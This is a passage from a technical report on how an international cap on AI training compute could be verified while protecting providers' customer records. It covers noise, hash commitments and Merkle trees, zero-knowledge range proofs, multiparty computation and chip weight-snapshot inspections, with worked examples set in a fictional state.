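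Suppose also that the treaty caps total training at 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter. An honest state does 1.9, and a cheating state does the same work plus one capped run, for a total of 2.9. The verifier sees only the noisy figure. If it accepts wrongly accusing the honest state in 5% of quarters, it can challenge only figures above 4.2, and it will catch the cheating state 14% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ε.

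| ε | Typical noise (× 10^26 FLOP) | How sure an outsider can become about one customer's capped run, starting at 50% | Chance of catching one extra capped run, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 62% | 8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99% | 97% |

The last two columns rise together because one customer's legal run and one extra run of the same size change the total by the same amount, so noise that hides the legal run also hides the extra one. No statistical test can get around this, because the privacy guarantee caps the chance of catching the cheat at e^ε times the false alarm rate.

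Compute accounting would also be less accurate. If the declared figure is typically off by a whole capped run, the unexplained remainder is off by the same amount, before counting any error in the utilization estimate.

Publishing repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Over four quarters the noise partly averages out, which helps the verifier notice a state that breaks the limit every quarter but also helps outsiders identify a customer who trains at the same scale every quarter. The privacy losses add up, so four releases at ε = 1 can reveal as much about that customer as one release at ε = 4.

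Noise works better for small customers. To protect anyone who used no more than 10^24 FLOP, the state could set ε at 1 and b at 10^24. The published total would then be within 0.03 × 10^26 FLOP of the truth in 95% of quarters, and an extra capped run would stand out. This would protect a university or a start-up but give Juniper almost no protection.

Adding noise to the reported total could also work for a total cap in a much larger country, if the parties accepted errors of a few percent. A state with a hundred times as much training, 190 × 10^26 FLOP, could hide one customer's capped run with noise that stayed within 1.6% of the total in 95% of quarters. The verifier still couldn't detect a single extra run, which might not matter much under such a large total cap but would matter as much as before under a per-run cap.

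If the state draws the random number alone, it can exceed the limit by 10^26 FLOP and claim that the noise was −10^26 that quarter. The verifier couldn't check the claim without seeing the true total, so the two sides would have to generate the noise together, using a method that ensured neither side could choose or learn it.

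## Committing to detailed records and opening a few of them

Instead of adding noise, a state could keep its records exact but secret, publish something that stops it from changing them later, and show the other parties a few records at a time. Arms control researchers have discussed this since at least 1990, when Richard Garwin proposed it for declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, saw a benefit in starting before any treaty exists, because a state could later use the warhead records it had fixed early to show a warhead's history.

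### Fixing records without showing them

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a message of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash, typically 256 or 512 bits long. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Anyone can calculate a hash quickly, but nobody should be able to work out the message from its hash or find two messages with the same hash.

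A state can commit to a message it hasn't shown by publishing a hash of it. A sound commitment is hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning that the state can't later pass off a different message as the original. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that AI companies could commit to a model's training data this way without revealing the data.

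### The North Korean escrow

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed using commitments to resolve a deadlock over North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear and missile sites early in the talks. If the talks collapsed, North Korea would have handed over a list of targets. Under their scheme, North Korea would write the full declaration at the start but publish only a hash, short enough to bring to the talks on a piece of paper.

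With a single hash of the whole declaration, North Korea would have to reveal all of it to prove any part. The scheme therefore uses a Merkle tree. The state hashes each piece of data separately, and these hashes are the leaves of the tree. It joins neighboring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the new hashes until only one is left. This last hash, called the root, commits the state to every piece and is all the state has to publish.

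Each leaf in the North Korean tree stands for a place. Philippe and his coauthors lay a grid over the country, with points about a mile apart, one for every minute of latitude and longitude. The grid spans seven degrees of longitude and six of latitude:

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

A point's two grid coordinates, each written as nine binary digits, form an 18-bit key. Each digit gives a left or right turn on the path from the root to that point's leaf. North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, and each of the other leaves commits it to the claim that nothing is at its point. To open a leaf, North Korea would show its contents and the 18 neighboring hashes along the path. Inspectors could check that these produce the published root hash, without learning anything about any other place.

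North Korea could also open a single leaf in stages. The outer message gives the site's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner message that lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium stored there. North Korea could show the outer message when the talks reached that site and the inner one shortly before an inspection. The outer message also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number.

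The paper describes how this could work during a freeze, in which North Korea would stop producing weapons material and agree not to move weapons between sites. Inspectors would visit the sites it has opened and compare what they find with the declaration. Each match would make the unopened entries more believable, especially if the inspectors choose the sites at random. North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and start with sites that are already known. That would be easier to negotiate but would provide weaker evidence, because North Korea could leave any false entries until last.

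If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could send North Korea the coordinates, which correspond to exactly one leaf. North Korea would then have to prove whether it had declared a site there. If it had, both sides would wait for the planned inspection. If it hadn't, inspectors would make a special visit to check for forbidden activity. Since North Korea can't know which sites the United States has found, it has a reason to declare all of them from the beginning. The strength of that reason depends on how good it believes American intelligence is.

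States could also make a new commitment each period, digitally signing it together with a hash of the previous signed commitment. To rewrite an old declaration, a state would then have to change every later one, and the other parties would already hold copies. Perry and Zhukov apply the same chaining to individual warheads, adding an entry whenever someone moves or services one. They estimate that 10,000 entries a day for 30 years would require the other side to store only about 22 gigabytes.

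The scheme works only if a state cannot find two declarations with the same hash. Otherwise, it could publish that hash and later show whichever declaration suited it. For a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search for such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. But flaws in the hash function can make the search much easier. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment remains binding as long as one of them is sound. Perry and Zhukov's prototype uses one American and one Russian function, because neither government would trust the other's choice.

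### The same tree for computing records

Suppose one provider in the fictional state has four customers in the first quarter and makes a leaf for each.

| Leaf | Customer | Chips | Dates | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Juniper | 25,700 | January 1 to March 31 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | Linden Hospitals | 1,000 | January 10 to February 8 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Weather service | 2,000 | January 1 to March 31 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
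| 4 | Maple Chat | 4,000 | February 1 to March 31 | 8.2 × 10^24 |

The provider draws a random number r for each leaf and calculates the following hashes, where H is the hash function and ‖ means that two strings are joined end to end:

h1 = H(r1 ‖ record 1), and likewise h2, h3 and h4

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)

h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The state publishes the root in early April. If a verifier later asks about the weather service, the provider shows record 3, its random number r3, and the hashes h4 and h12. The verifier calculates h3 from record 3 and r3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this matches the published root, record 3 is the one the provider committed to in April. The verifier sees the two other hashes but no other customer's record.

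*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes something similar for evidence of what the chips did. Devices on a data center's network cables capture the traffic. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a secure environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. The design commits operators to much more than a bill would, partly because Cankaya expects that checking only total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert AI development. It is also meant for rules on deployment, so verifying a training cap alone might require less.

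### Why every leaf needs a random number

Without the random numbers, the verifier could work out record 4 from h4. Suppose there are 500 plausible customers, 1,000 plausible numbers of chips (in steps of 100) and 4,095 possible combinations of start and end dates in the quarter. If utilization is fixed, the FLOP figure follows from the rest, so there are about two billion possible records. A computer that hashed a billion of them a second would find the one that gives h4 in about two seconds. Including a secret 256-bit random number in each leaf multiplies the possibilities by 2^256, which makes the search infeasible.

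The problem is worse when there are fewer possible entries. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report by Patton and Podvig for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, adapts the escrow for a state that promises to keep 200 of its 300 missile silos empty. The state publishes a hash for each entry in its list of empty silos. Anyone could decode a plain list of hashes immediately by hashing all 300 silo names and looking for matches, so the state adds a long random number to each name before hashing it. The report's worked example uses ten-digit numbers, which would be too short in practice because a computer making a billion guesses a second could try every combination of name and number in 50 minutes.

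A provider would not have to store millions of random numbers, because it could derive them all from one secret key, as Perry and Zhukov do. They also hide each field of an entry separately, so that a state can reveal where a warhead was without revealing who handled it. A provider could do the same with computing records. It could open the chips and dates of every leaf, let the verifier add up the chip-hours, and keep customers' names hidden until there was a reason to ask for one.

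### What a commitment can and can't guarantee

A commitment prevents a state from tailoring its records to an accusation. Suppose an employee tells the verifier in October that 33,000 chips in the fictional state spent the whole first quarter training one model, which would have exceeded the cap. The state published the root in April, before it knew what the verifier would ask, so it can't now substitute records that give those chips a different use. If the committed records assign the chips to a customer's chatbot, the state can't change that account when the verifier questions the customer.

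The state can also disclose its records gradually, as it comes to trust the other parties, and if the treaty collapses, the unopened ones stay secret. Records already opened remain known, however, and repeated openings expose more customers. If the verifier opens a random tenth of the records every quarter, a customer with one record per quarter has a 57% chance of having at least one opened within two years. An opened record can also reveal something about a closed one. In Perry and Zhukov's system, a reader who sees that a warhead was serviced in Texas, and not moved, can infer that the previous entry had the same location.

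A commitment doesn't guarantee that a record is true, because a provider can hash a false record as easily as an accurate one and every later check against the root will succeed. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system depends on accurate data, but they think the American and Russian warhead databases are reliable because errors could lead to a lost weapon and foreign intelligence might notice fake records. Cloud providers have a comparable reason to keep accurate records, since they want to be paid. A developer that trains on its own chips lacks that reason because it has no customer to bill for the computing.

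Opening a record therefore helps only if the verifier can compare it with something else. In the North Korean case, the warheads should still be there when the inspectors arrive. Once a training run ends, the chips are free for other work, so an inspector who comes in June can't observe what the chips did in February. The provider would have to preserve evidence, such as copies of the unfinished model and the training code, and put hashes of that evidence in the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that in some futures the information needed to repeat a workload could be as sensitive for a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

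The root also doesn't show whether the provider left out a run. The North Korean grid reduces this problem because it has a leaf for every place, so leaving out a site means making a false statement about a particular location. A treaty could use the same kind of grid for data centers. For known chips, the equivalent would be a leaf for every chip on every day. The fictional fleet would need nine million leaves per quarter and keys of 24 binary digits, 17 for the chip and 7 for the day. To hide a run, the provider would have to mark those chips as idle or invent another use for them, and the verifier could compare either claim with power readings. Chips that the state never declared would still have no leaves.

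### What random opening catches

If a verifier opens *n* of *N* records at random and *d* of them are false, the chance of opening at least one false record is

1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table applies this to 1,000 records. It assumes that the verifier recognizes a false record whenever it opens one.

| False records | Chance of catching at least one by opening 100 | Records to open for a 95% chance |
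|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 3 | 27% | 631 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 30 | 96% | 94 |

If checks detect only 80% of the false records they examine, the chance of finding at least one of ten false records drops from 65% to about 57%, and the chance of finding a single false record drops from 10% to 8%.

Sampling works well when a violation requires many false entries. Patton and Podvig consider a state that keeps 150 missiles in its silos but claims to have no more than 100. If 50 of the 200 entries on its list of empty silos are false, inspecting one silo chosen at random from the list has a one in four chance of exposing the violation, and inspecting four has a 68% chance. But a single training run can break a per-run cap, and a provider may have to falsify only one record to hide it. The verifier would have to open nearly every record to be confident of finding the false one.

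A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the consequences are severe enough. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The loss must therefore exceed about one and a half times the gain if the probability is 65%, and ten times the gain if it is 10%. A loss that large may be hard to impose if the gain is a model that confers a decisive advantage.

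Honest mistakes make enforcement harder, because sampling would turn up ten clerical errors among 1,000 records just as often as ten lies. Cankaya worries that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical mismatch as a violation, and that a cheat could pass off real violations as malfunctions. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of either error or malice.

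Baker and colleagues point out that if a record's hash determines whether it gets checked, a prover can make small changes to the record until it would not be selected. This would be easy with a random number in every leaf, because the provider could draw another number. The verifier should therefore choose which records to check after the state has published the root. Patton and Podvig use a public source of random numbers run by the Universidad de Chile and make the draw the day before the inspection, too late for the state to remove a missile from the chosen silo.

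They also open two entries each time, in case the state has listed some silos twice, but this is weak protection. If the state with 150 missiles listed 50 empty silos twice instead of adding false ones, every inspection would find an empty silo, and opening two entries would reveal a duplicate only about once in 400 draws. A cloud provider could likewise enter a genuine rental twice to account for the chip-hours of a secret run. Each copy would pass a check on its own, and a verifier who opened 100 of 1,000 records would see both copies only 1% of the time. If the commitment had one leaf for each chip on each day, there would be no place for the second copy.

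Such a tree would also make a single violation much easier to find, because an illegal run has to be large. In the fictional state, a run above the cap fills at least 32% of the quarter's leaves. If the verifier opens ten leaves at random, it has a 98% chance of opening at least one from the run. In a fleet of a million chips, that chance falls to 28%, and the verifier would have to open 100 leaves to raise it to 96%. The verifier would still have to recognize that the leaf was false, for instance by checking preserved evidence of what that chip did that day.

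But random draws also tend to select the largest legal customers. Juniper rents about 25% of the chips in the fictional fleet, so ten draws have a 95% chance of opening at least one of its leaves. The companies with the most confidential information would then have records opened almost every quarter, unless the state could prove something about all the records at once without opening any of them.

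## Proving a cap was kept without showing the records

A state could prove a statement about all the records at once without opening any of them, instead of opening some at random. For a per-run cap, the statement might be that no owner used more than the cap and that the records add up to the declared total. A zero-knowledge proof can show that this is true of the committed records without revealing any individual figure. An owner whose legal runs together exceed the cap would need a separate proof for each run. Otherwise the mathematics is fairly simple, because the statement involves only adding and comparing.

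### Adding figures nobody can see

A hash hides a figure, but nobody can add hashes. The hashes of 3 and 4 are no help in calculating a hash of 7. A Pedersen commitment also hides a figure, but in a form that allows addition. *SilentLedger* (2025), a design for auditing private payments, writes it as

C = vG + rH

Here v is the figure and r is a random number, and the state keeps both secret. G and H are two public points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added to give another point on the same curve. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

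(v1G + r1H) + (v2G + r2H) = (v1 + v2)G + (r1 + r2)H

*Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026) points out that anyone can do this addition without knowing the figures. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust the state's arithmetic.

Suppose a state has three records from two owners. Compute is measured in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the cap of 10^26 FLOP is written as 10. The table uses the ordinary numbers 101 and 997 in place of the points G and H to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

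| Record | Figure v | Random number r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner X, first rental | 3 | 5 | 5,288 |
| Owner X, second rental | 4 | 8 | 8,380 |
| Owner Y, only rental | 6 | 2 | 2,600 |
| Sum for owner X | 7 | 13 | 13,668 |
| Sum of all records | 13 | 15 | 16,268 |

The verifier sees only the commitments and adds them up itself. The state then declares a total of 13 and reveals that the random numbers add up to 15. The verifier calculates 13 × 101 + 15 × 997 = 16,268, which matches the sum of the commitments. It now knows that the three records add up to 13, but not how the 13 divides among them.

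Ordinary numbers would not be secure. The state could later claim that the first figure was 1,000 instead of 3, with −96 as the random number, because 1,000 × 101 − 96 × 997 is also 5,288. It can do this because it knows how 101 relates to 997. On a suitable elliptic curve, nobody can calculate how two points are related, provided that the parties choose the points in a way that doesn't reveal the relation, such as deriving them from a published text.

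A state with a large quantum computer could calculate that relation and make an old commitment appear to contain a false figure. It still couldn't read another state's commitments, because every possible figure fits any given commitment when paired with some random number. This secrecy matters for a treaty whose parties may store each other's data for decades. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a bank ledger with similar proofs that should also withstand quantum computers.

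### Proving that a sum is within the cap

A range proof shows that a hidden figure lies between two limits, and reveals nothing else about it. For owner X, the verifier first subtracts the owner's combined commitment from 10G. This gives a commitment to the unused part of the cap, which is 10 − 7 = 3. The state now has to show that this hidden number isn't negative. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) uses a standard method based on binary digits:

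1. The state writes 3 as 0011 and commits to each of the four digits.
2. It proves that each commitment contains either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
3. The verifier multiplies the four commitments by 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adds them up. The state shows that the result commits to the same number as the subtraction did.

Four binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 15. If owner X had used 11 units, the remainder would be −1, which is outside that range.

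For step 2, the verifier can send the state a random number. The state splits this number into two parts and answers one part as if the digit were 0 and the other as if it were 1. It can fake an answer to one part in advance, but not to both, because it doesn't yet know what the parts must add up to. So at least one answer must be genuine, and the verifier can't tell which.

In practice a treaty would use a smaller unit. If records were in units of 10^20 FLOP, the cap of 10^26 FLOP would be 1,000,000 units, and the unused part of the cap could be written in 20 binary digits.

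Each record also needs its own range proof. Otherwise a state could hide a 12-unit run by inventing a record of −3 for the same owner, which would bring the sum down to 9.

Under a cap on total compute, the state could use the range proof to show that the national total is within the cap without ever publishing the total. Outsiders could then no longer work out Juniper's compute by subtraction.

The verifier still has to compare the proven total with the computing that the chips could have done. The records must therefore cover inference and other work as well as training, which brings the fictional state's total to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier's own estimate is between 3.0 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the state can prove that its hidden sum lies in that range. The state could also commit to the chip-hours in each record, so that the verifier could add up the commitments for each data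 center. With a fixed utilization of 40%, the verifier could convert hidden chip-hours into hidden FLOP by multiplying the commitment by 1.44 × 10^18. If utilization differs from record to record and is also secret, adding commitments isn't enough, and the state needs a more general kind of proof.

### Hiding which records belong together

In the example, the verifier knew that two of the rentals had the same owner. zkLedger, a system for banks, avoids revealing this kind of link. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025), it keeps a table with a row for each transaction, a column for each bank and a Pedersen commitment in every cell. An auditor can ask for sums, averages or ratios and check the answers against the table. For computing power, each row could be a rental and each column an owner, with a commitment to zero wherever an owner was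 not involved in a rental. Nobody could tell the zeros from the other cells, but the verifier could still add up each column.

Such a table would need 200,000 cells for 1,000 rentals and 200 owners, and the survey identifies poor scaling as zkLedger's main disadvantage. The number of columns also reveals how many owners there are.

### One owner at three providers

A provider can prove statements about its own customers, but it can't count what a customer's owner used at rival providers. The holding company behind Alder Analytics, Birch Research and Cedar Labs rented from all three providers in the fictional state, and only the combined total of 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP exceeded the cap. The providers could use secure multiparty computation to calculate that total without showing one another their figures.

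The table uses units of 10^24 FLOP, so the cap is 100. Each provider splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to the figure once the thousands are dropped (so 1,047 counts as 47). It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two providers.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Hidden figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From provider A | 612 | 250 | 185 | 47 |
| From provider B | 404 | 77 | 550 | 31 |
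| From provider C | 129 | 333 | 569 | 31 |
| Sum without thousands | 145 | 660 | 304 | 109 |

Each provider adds up its column and announces the result. The three results add up to 1,109. Dropping the thousands leaves 109, which is over the cap. A single share is a random number, so it reveals nothing about the figure behind it.

Provider A can subtract its own 47 from the announced total and learn that its two rivals supplied 62 between them. To prevent this, the providers could keep calculating with the shares and announce only whether the total exceeds 100. Comparing hidden numbers takes more messages than adding them, but it is a well-known problem.

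The providers must also avoid revealing who their customers are. Each could enter a figure for every owner on a national register, with zero for those who aren't its customers, since shares of zero look like any other shares. *CloudMine* (2012) reported that general-purpose methods needed on the order of seconds for a sum between two parties. At five seconds each, the sums for 5,000 owners would take only about seven hours, though a third provider and a comparison with the cap would add to that.

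*Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) finds that multiparty computation is best suited to structured calculations such as these sums. It adds that an electricity company using the method could truthfully say it had only computed a result jointly, without sharing its customers' data. Cloud providers might find the same assurance useful.

Privacy depends on the providers not pooling their shares. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) proposes that hospitals and banks divide their data among large cloud companies in this way, and considers it reasonable to assume that the companies won't collude because they have economic reasons not to. Under a treaty, however, the providers may all answer to one government. That government could already demand their customer lists, so the more serious danger is that it orders them to enter false figures. The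 joint calculation could check each figure against a commitment the provider published earlier, but that commitment could itself have been to a false figure.

### The warhead-tracking prototype

Perry and Zhukov's system for nuclear warheads turns treaty rules into working proofs. It began as a proposal from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system gives each warhead a "passport," a chain of entries for events such as transport, repair and dismantlement. Each entry has eleven fields, including the time, the location, the people responsible and a hash of the previous entry.

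For each new entry, the state sends the other side a commitment and a zkSNARK, which is a short proof that a program ran correctly on hidden data. The program checks the new entry and the previous one against the treaty's rules. To make the rules realistic, Perry and Zhukov consulted retired US defense officials who had worked on the American and Russian warhead databases. An entry must be later than the one before, a journey must take a plausible length of time, and some operations may take place only at designated sites. If a warhead passes to a rail crew, a shipment must follow. The other state checks the proof immediately and stores the commitment. It can't tell from them which warhead the entry concerns, or even how many warheads there are.

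An honest state will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. In one example, the treaty allows 72 to 80 hours to move a warhead by train from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-on-Amur, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia proves that it has marked the entry as an exception and reveals the field that explains why. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission. A computing ledger would need a similar procedure for billing errors and broken meters.

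The system hashes the same data with an American function, SHA-256, and a Russian one, GOST R 34.11.94, then joins the two results end to end, which makes the proofs much larger. Engineers measure a proof's size in constraints, the elementary equations that the hidden data must satisfy. Each national version has about 23 million. Proving that one field belongs to a committed entry takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 alone, compared with 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs.

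The code is public and consists of 1,376 lines of Python and 2,643 lines of ZoKrates, a language for writing such proofs. Perry and Zhukov tested it with 92 Russian and 59 American cases on a rented server with 64 gigabytes of memory. Preparing the hidden data took about 4 minutes 25 seconds on average, and generating the proof took another 32 minutes 50 seconds. The proof was 384 bytes long, and checking it took about 0.02 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 entries a day would require about 260 such servers. A thousand computing records with equally complicated rules would take one server 26 days, which is acceptable for a quarterly declaration.

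The prototype covers less than a training cap would require. Its proofs compare each entry with the one before it and never add up warheads, so they wouldn't show that a stockpile was below a limit. The data were also invented, though Perry and Zhukov tried to make them realistic.

Groth16, the type of zkSNARK they use, has a further weakness. It relies on public parameters generated once at the start, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate them could forge proofs. The two states would therefore have to generate the parameters together. The range proofs in *SilentLedger* avoid this problem because they need no secret setup.

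Simpler rules can make the proofs much faster. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) applies Groth16 to AI companies' bills for language model use. For each call, its program checks the charges and whether they belong to the right request. On ordinary processors, generating a proof took about 0.15 seconds and checking it took 0.015 seconds.

The time needed to produce a ledger proof depends on the number of records and the complexity of the rules, not on how much computing the records describe. An entry for 10^26 FLOP takes no longer to prove than one for 10^20. Proving the training computation itself takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that one system needs two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes.

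### Lessons from cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange has a similar problem. Its customers want to know that it can repay everyone, but don't want it to publish their balances. In a proof of liabilities, the exchange commits to every balance and shows that the hidden balances add up to a published total. Anyone can compare that total with the exchange's assets, and each customer can check that the commitment includes their own balance.

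Many exchanges use a Merkle tree for this. *LPOR* (2026) notes that the public can't recalculate the total from the tree and that ordinary users find the check difficult. Zero-knowledge versions prove the total, but they are more complex, and people without technical training can hardly check them.

*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) warns that an exchange can leave accounts out and still produce a valid proof. The main safeguard is that customers can check whether their own accounts were included. If an exchange omits 1,000 accounts and each affected customer has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one notices is over 99.99%.

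This safeguard relies on depositors to complain when their accounts are missing, since they have lost something. It is much weaker for a training cap, because a developer whose illegal run is missing is complicit in hiding it and will keep quiet.

Checks by customers would still make it harder to cover up the missing run. If a provider leaves out a run that used 76 million chip-hours, it has to account for those hours elsewhere. It could inflate the records of a hundred honest customers, but any of them might look up their own entry and object. Inventing customers would be safer for the provider, because no real customer would check those entries.

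The survey also warns that a proof of solvency covers only one moment, so an exchange can move its assets immediately afterward. Computing records cover a whole quarter, but a long run can still straddle two. With Pedersen commitments, the verifier can add an owner's figures for both quarters and ask for a range proof of the sum. An owner who used 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP in each quarter would then exceed the cap, if the owner reported under the same identity in both.

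### What the verifier still learns

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true, but the statement and the data published with it can both be informative. If the state publishes one commitment per record, anyone can count the records. If the commitments are grouped by owner, anyone can count the owners and see how many rentals each one had. The state could prevent this by always publishing the same number of commitments, say 1,000 per quarter, and filling the unused places with zeros.

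Changes from one publication to the next can also reveal information. When a system updates a customer's balance, an observer may be able to see which part of the structure changed and infer that the customer was active. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* suggests pairing each customer with a second account that changes regularly to disguise this activity. A state that reports quarterly could instead make new commitments for every customer each time. Perry and Zhukov warn that satellite observations could help an adversary guess which warhead commitments belong together. If a provider published a commitment whenever a rental began, an observer could likewise match it with a jump in a data center's power use.

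The treaty should fix the limits used in a range proof in advance, because a verifier who could choose them could use repeated proofs to narrow down Juniper's figure. *McFIL* (2023), which presents a tool for measuring how much the result of a private calculation reveals, compares the logic of a range proof to the millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without naming their wealth. One answer reveals little, but a verifier could ask whether Juniper used less than half the cap, then, depending on the answer, less than one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten answers would narrow Juniper's figure to a range about a thousandth of the cap wide.

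### Proposals for computing records

As of December 2026, no published proposal appears to apply such proofs to cloud providers' customer records to verify a training cap. Of the eight agreement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include reports of compute use and four include cryptographic proofs of training, but the comparison has no category for proofs about the reports. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists two related tasks as unsolved: using providers' data to tell whether a training run exceeds a threshold while protecting customers' privacy, and detecting customers who split their work among accounts or providers.

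The nearest proposal is in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). A developer would commit to a maximum number of FLOP before training begins. Each proof about a training step would add that step's FLOP to a running total and check that the total was still below the maximum. The total would cover only one training run by one developer, so it wouldn't add up an owner's use at several providers. The proposal also relies on proofs of the training computation, which nobody has yet produced at anything like the scale of frontier training.

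Petrie and colleagues' chip-based scheme could prove a similar limit, but it needs new hardware. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* proves statements about billing records, but these concern whether the charges are right, and it tested the proofs on replayed calls to a small open model. Cankaya prefers to examine evidence on isolated computers and would use zero-knowledge proofs only as a fallback, "if and when they mature."

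Making sure the records can be trusted is harder than adding them up and comparing the total with the cap while keeping them secret. The mathematics is probably not the obstacle, since designers of bank ledgers and solvency proofs already use the same components. *Central Bank Digital Currencies*, for example, describes a South African Reserve Bank project that used Pedersen commitments and range proofs to keep payments private.

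### When a valid proof hides a violation

If a provider commits to 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that used 1.5 × 10^26, every proof will still succeed. The verifier may not know how the provider arrived at its figures. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, no major provider has published exactly how it allocates, measures and bills its customers' use. A developer with its own data center has even more freedom to misreport. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reports 80% inference and 20% training while using the whole facility for a single large training run.

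The proof could require each record to carry digital signatures from the provider, the customer and perhaps a meter. Signing would add little delay, since hashing and signing a receipt took less than a thousandth of a second in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, even with the key stored in isolation. Falsifying a record would then require several signers to collude. But a government can order its companies to sign, and a valid signature doesn't show that the figure is true.

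The proof also depends on honest identification of owners. If the register lists Alder Analytics, Birch Research and Cedar Labs as three independent companies, all three pass, with sums of 47, 31 and 31 units against a cap of 100. A proof can show that every record carries an identity issued by the register, but not that the register is right.

Hiding the records may make such deception harder to notice. An inspector who could read the three companies' entries might see that the rentals began on the same day and that the invoices went to the same address. Commitments and valid proofs alone would give the inspector no reason for suspicion. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes the same conflict at exchanges, where better protection of individual balances makes missing accounts harder to detect.

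Finally, the proof does not cover runs that nobody recorded. If the fictional state leaves out a run on 35,000 chips, the remaining records still add up and every owner in them is still within the cap. The comparison with measured capacity may expose the omission if the run used known chips and the verifier's estimate is good enough, but only a search for hidden data centers can expose a run on undeclared chips. Kimpson and colleagues raise the related problem that cryptographic proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation.

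Juniper's proof would therefore show that its committed figure was below the cap, but not that the figure was correct. To find out whether the run used 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to check the training itself.

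## Checking the training computation without taking the model

To check Juniper's figure, the verifier needs evidence that could only have come from the real computation. The model's weights are a good candidate, because every training step changes them and their values at any point depend on all the earlier steps. Shavit (2023) designed a verification scheme based on this dependence in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

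### Snapshots and inspections

Shavit's scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly halts the work, copies the weights in memory to the developer's storage and hashes them. The chip keeps the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand.
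2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a registry, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. They can visit the data center or have the chips brought to a neutral site.
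4. For every hash they find, the developer has to produce a transcript of training that leads to those weights.

Each chip holds only a slice of a large model, but each slice contains millions of numbers or more, so unrelated training would practically never produce the same slice.

The inspectors don't need to examine many chips. To catch a run with probability *p*, they have to sample *s* chips in each inspection period:

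s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

Here Tm is the length of the inspection period in days, T is the length of the run, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day. The share of the fleet that the run occupies is q:

q = H ÷ (a × T × C)

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and C is the number of chips. Shavit cautiously assumes that the chips work at their full rated speed, because a run on faster chips needs fewer of them and is harder to find. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days would use 12,900 of the fictional state's 100,000 chips. With one snapshot every ten days and one inspection round per quarter, inspectors who sample 17 chips have a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. For the same run in a fleet of a million chips, they would need to sample 178.

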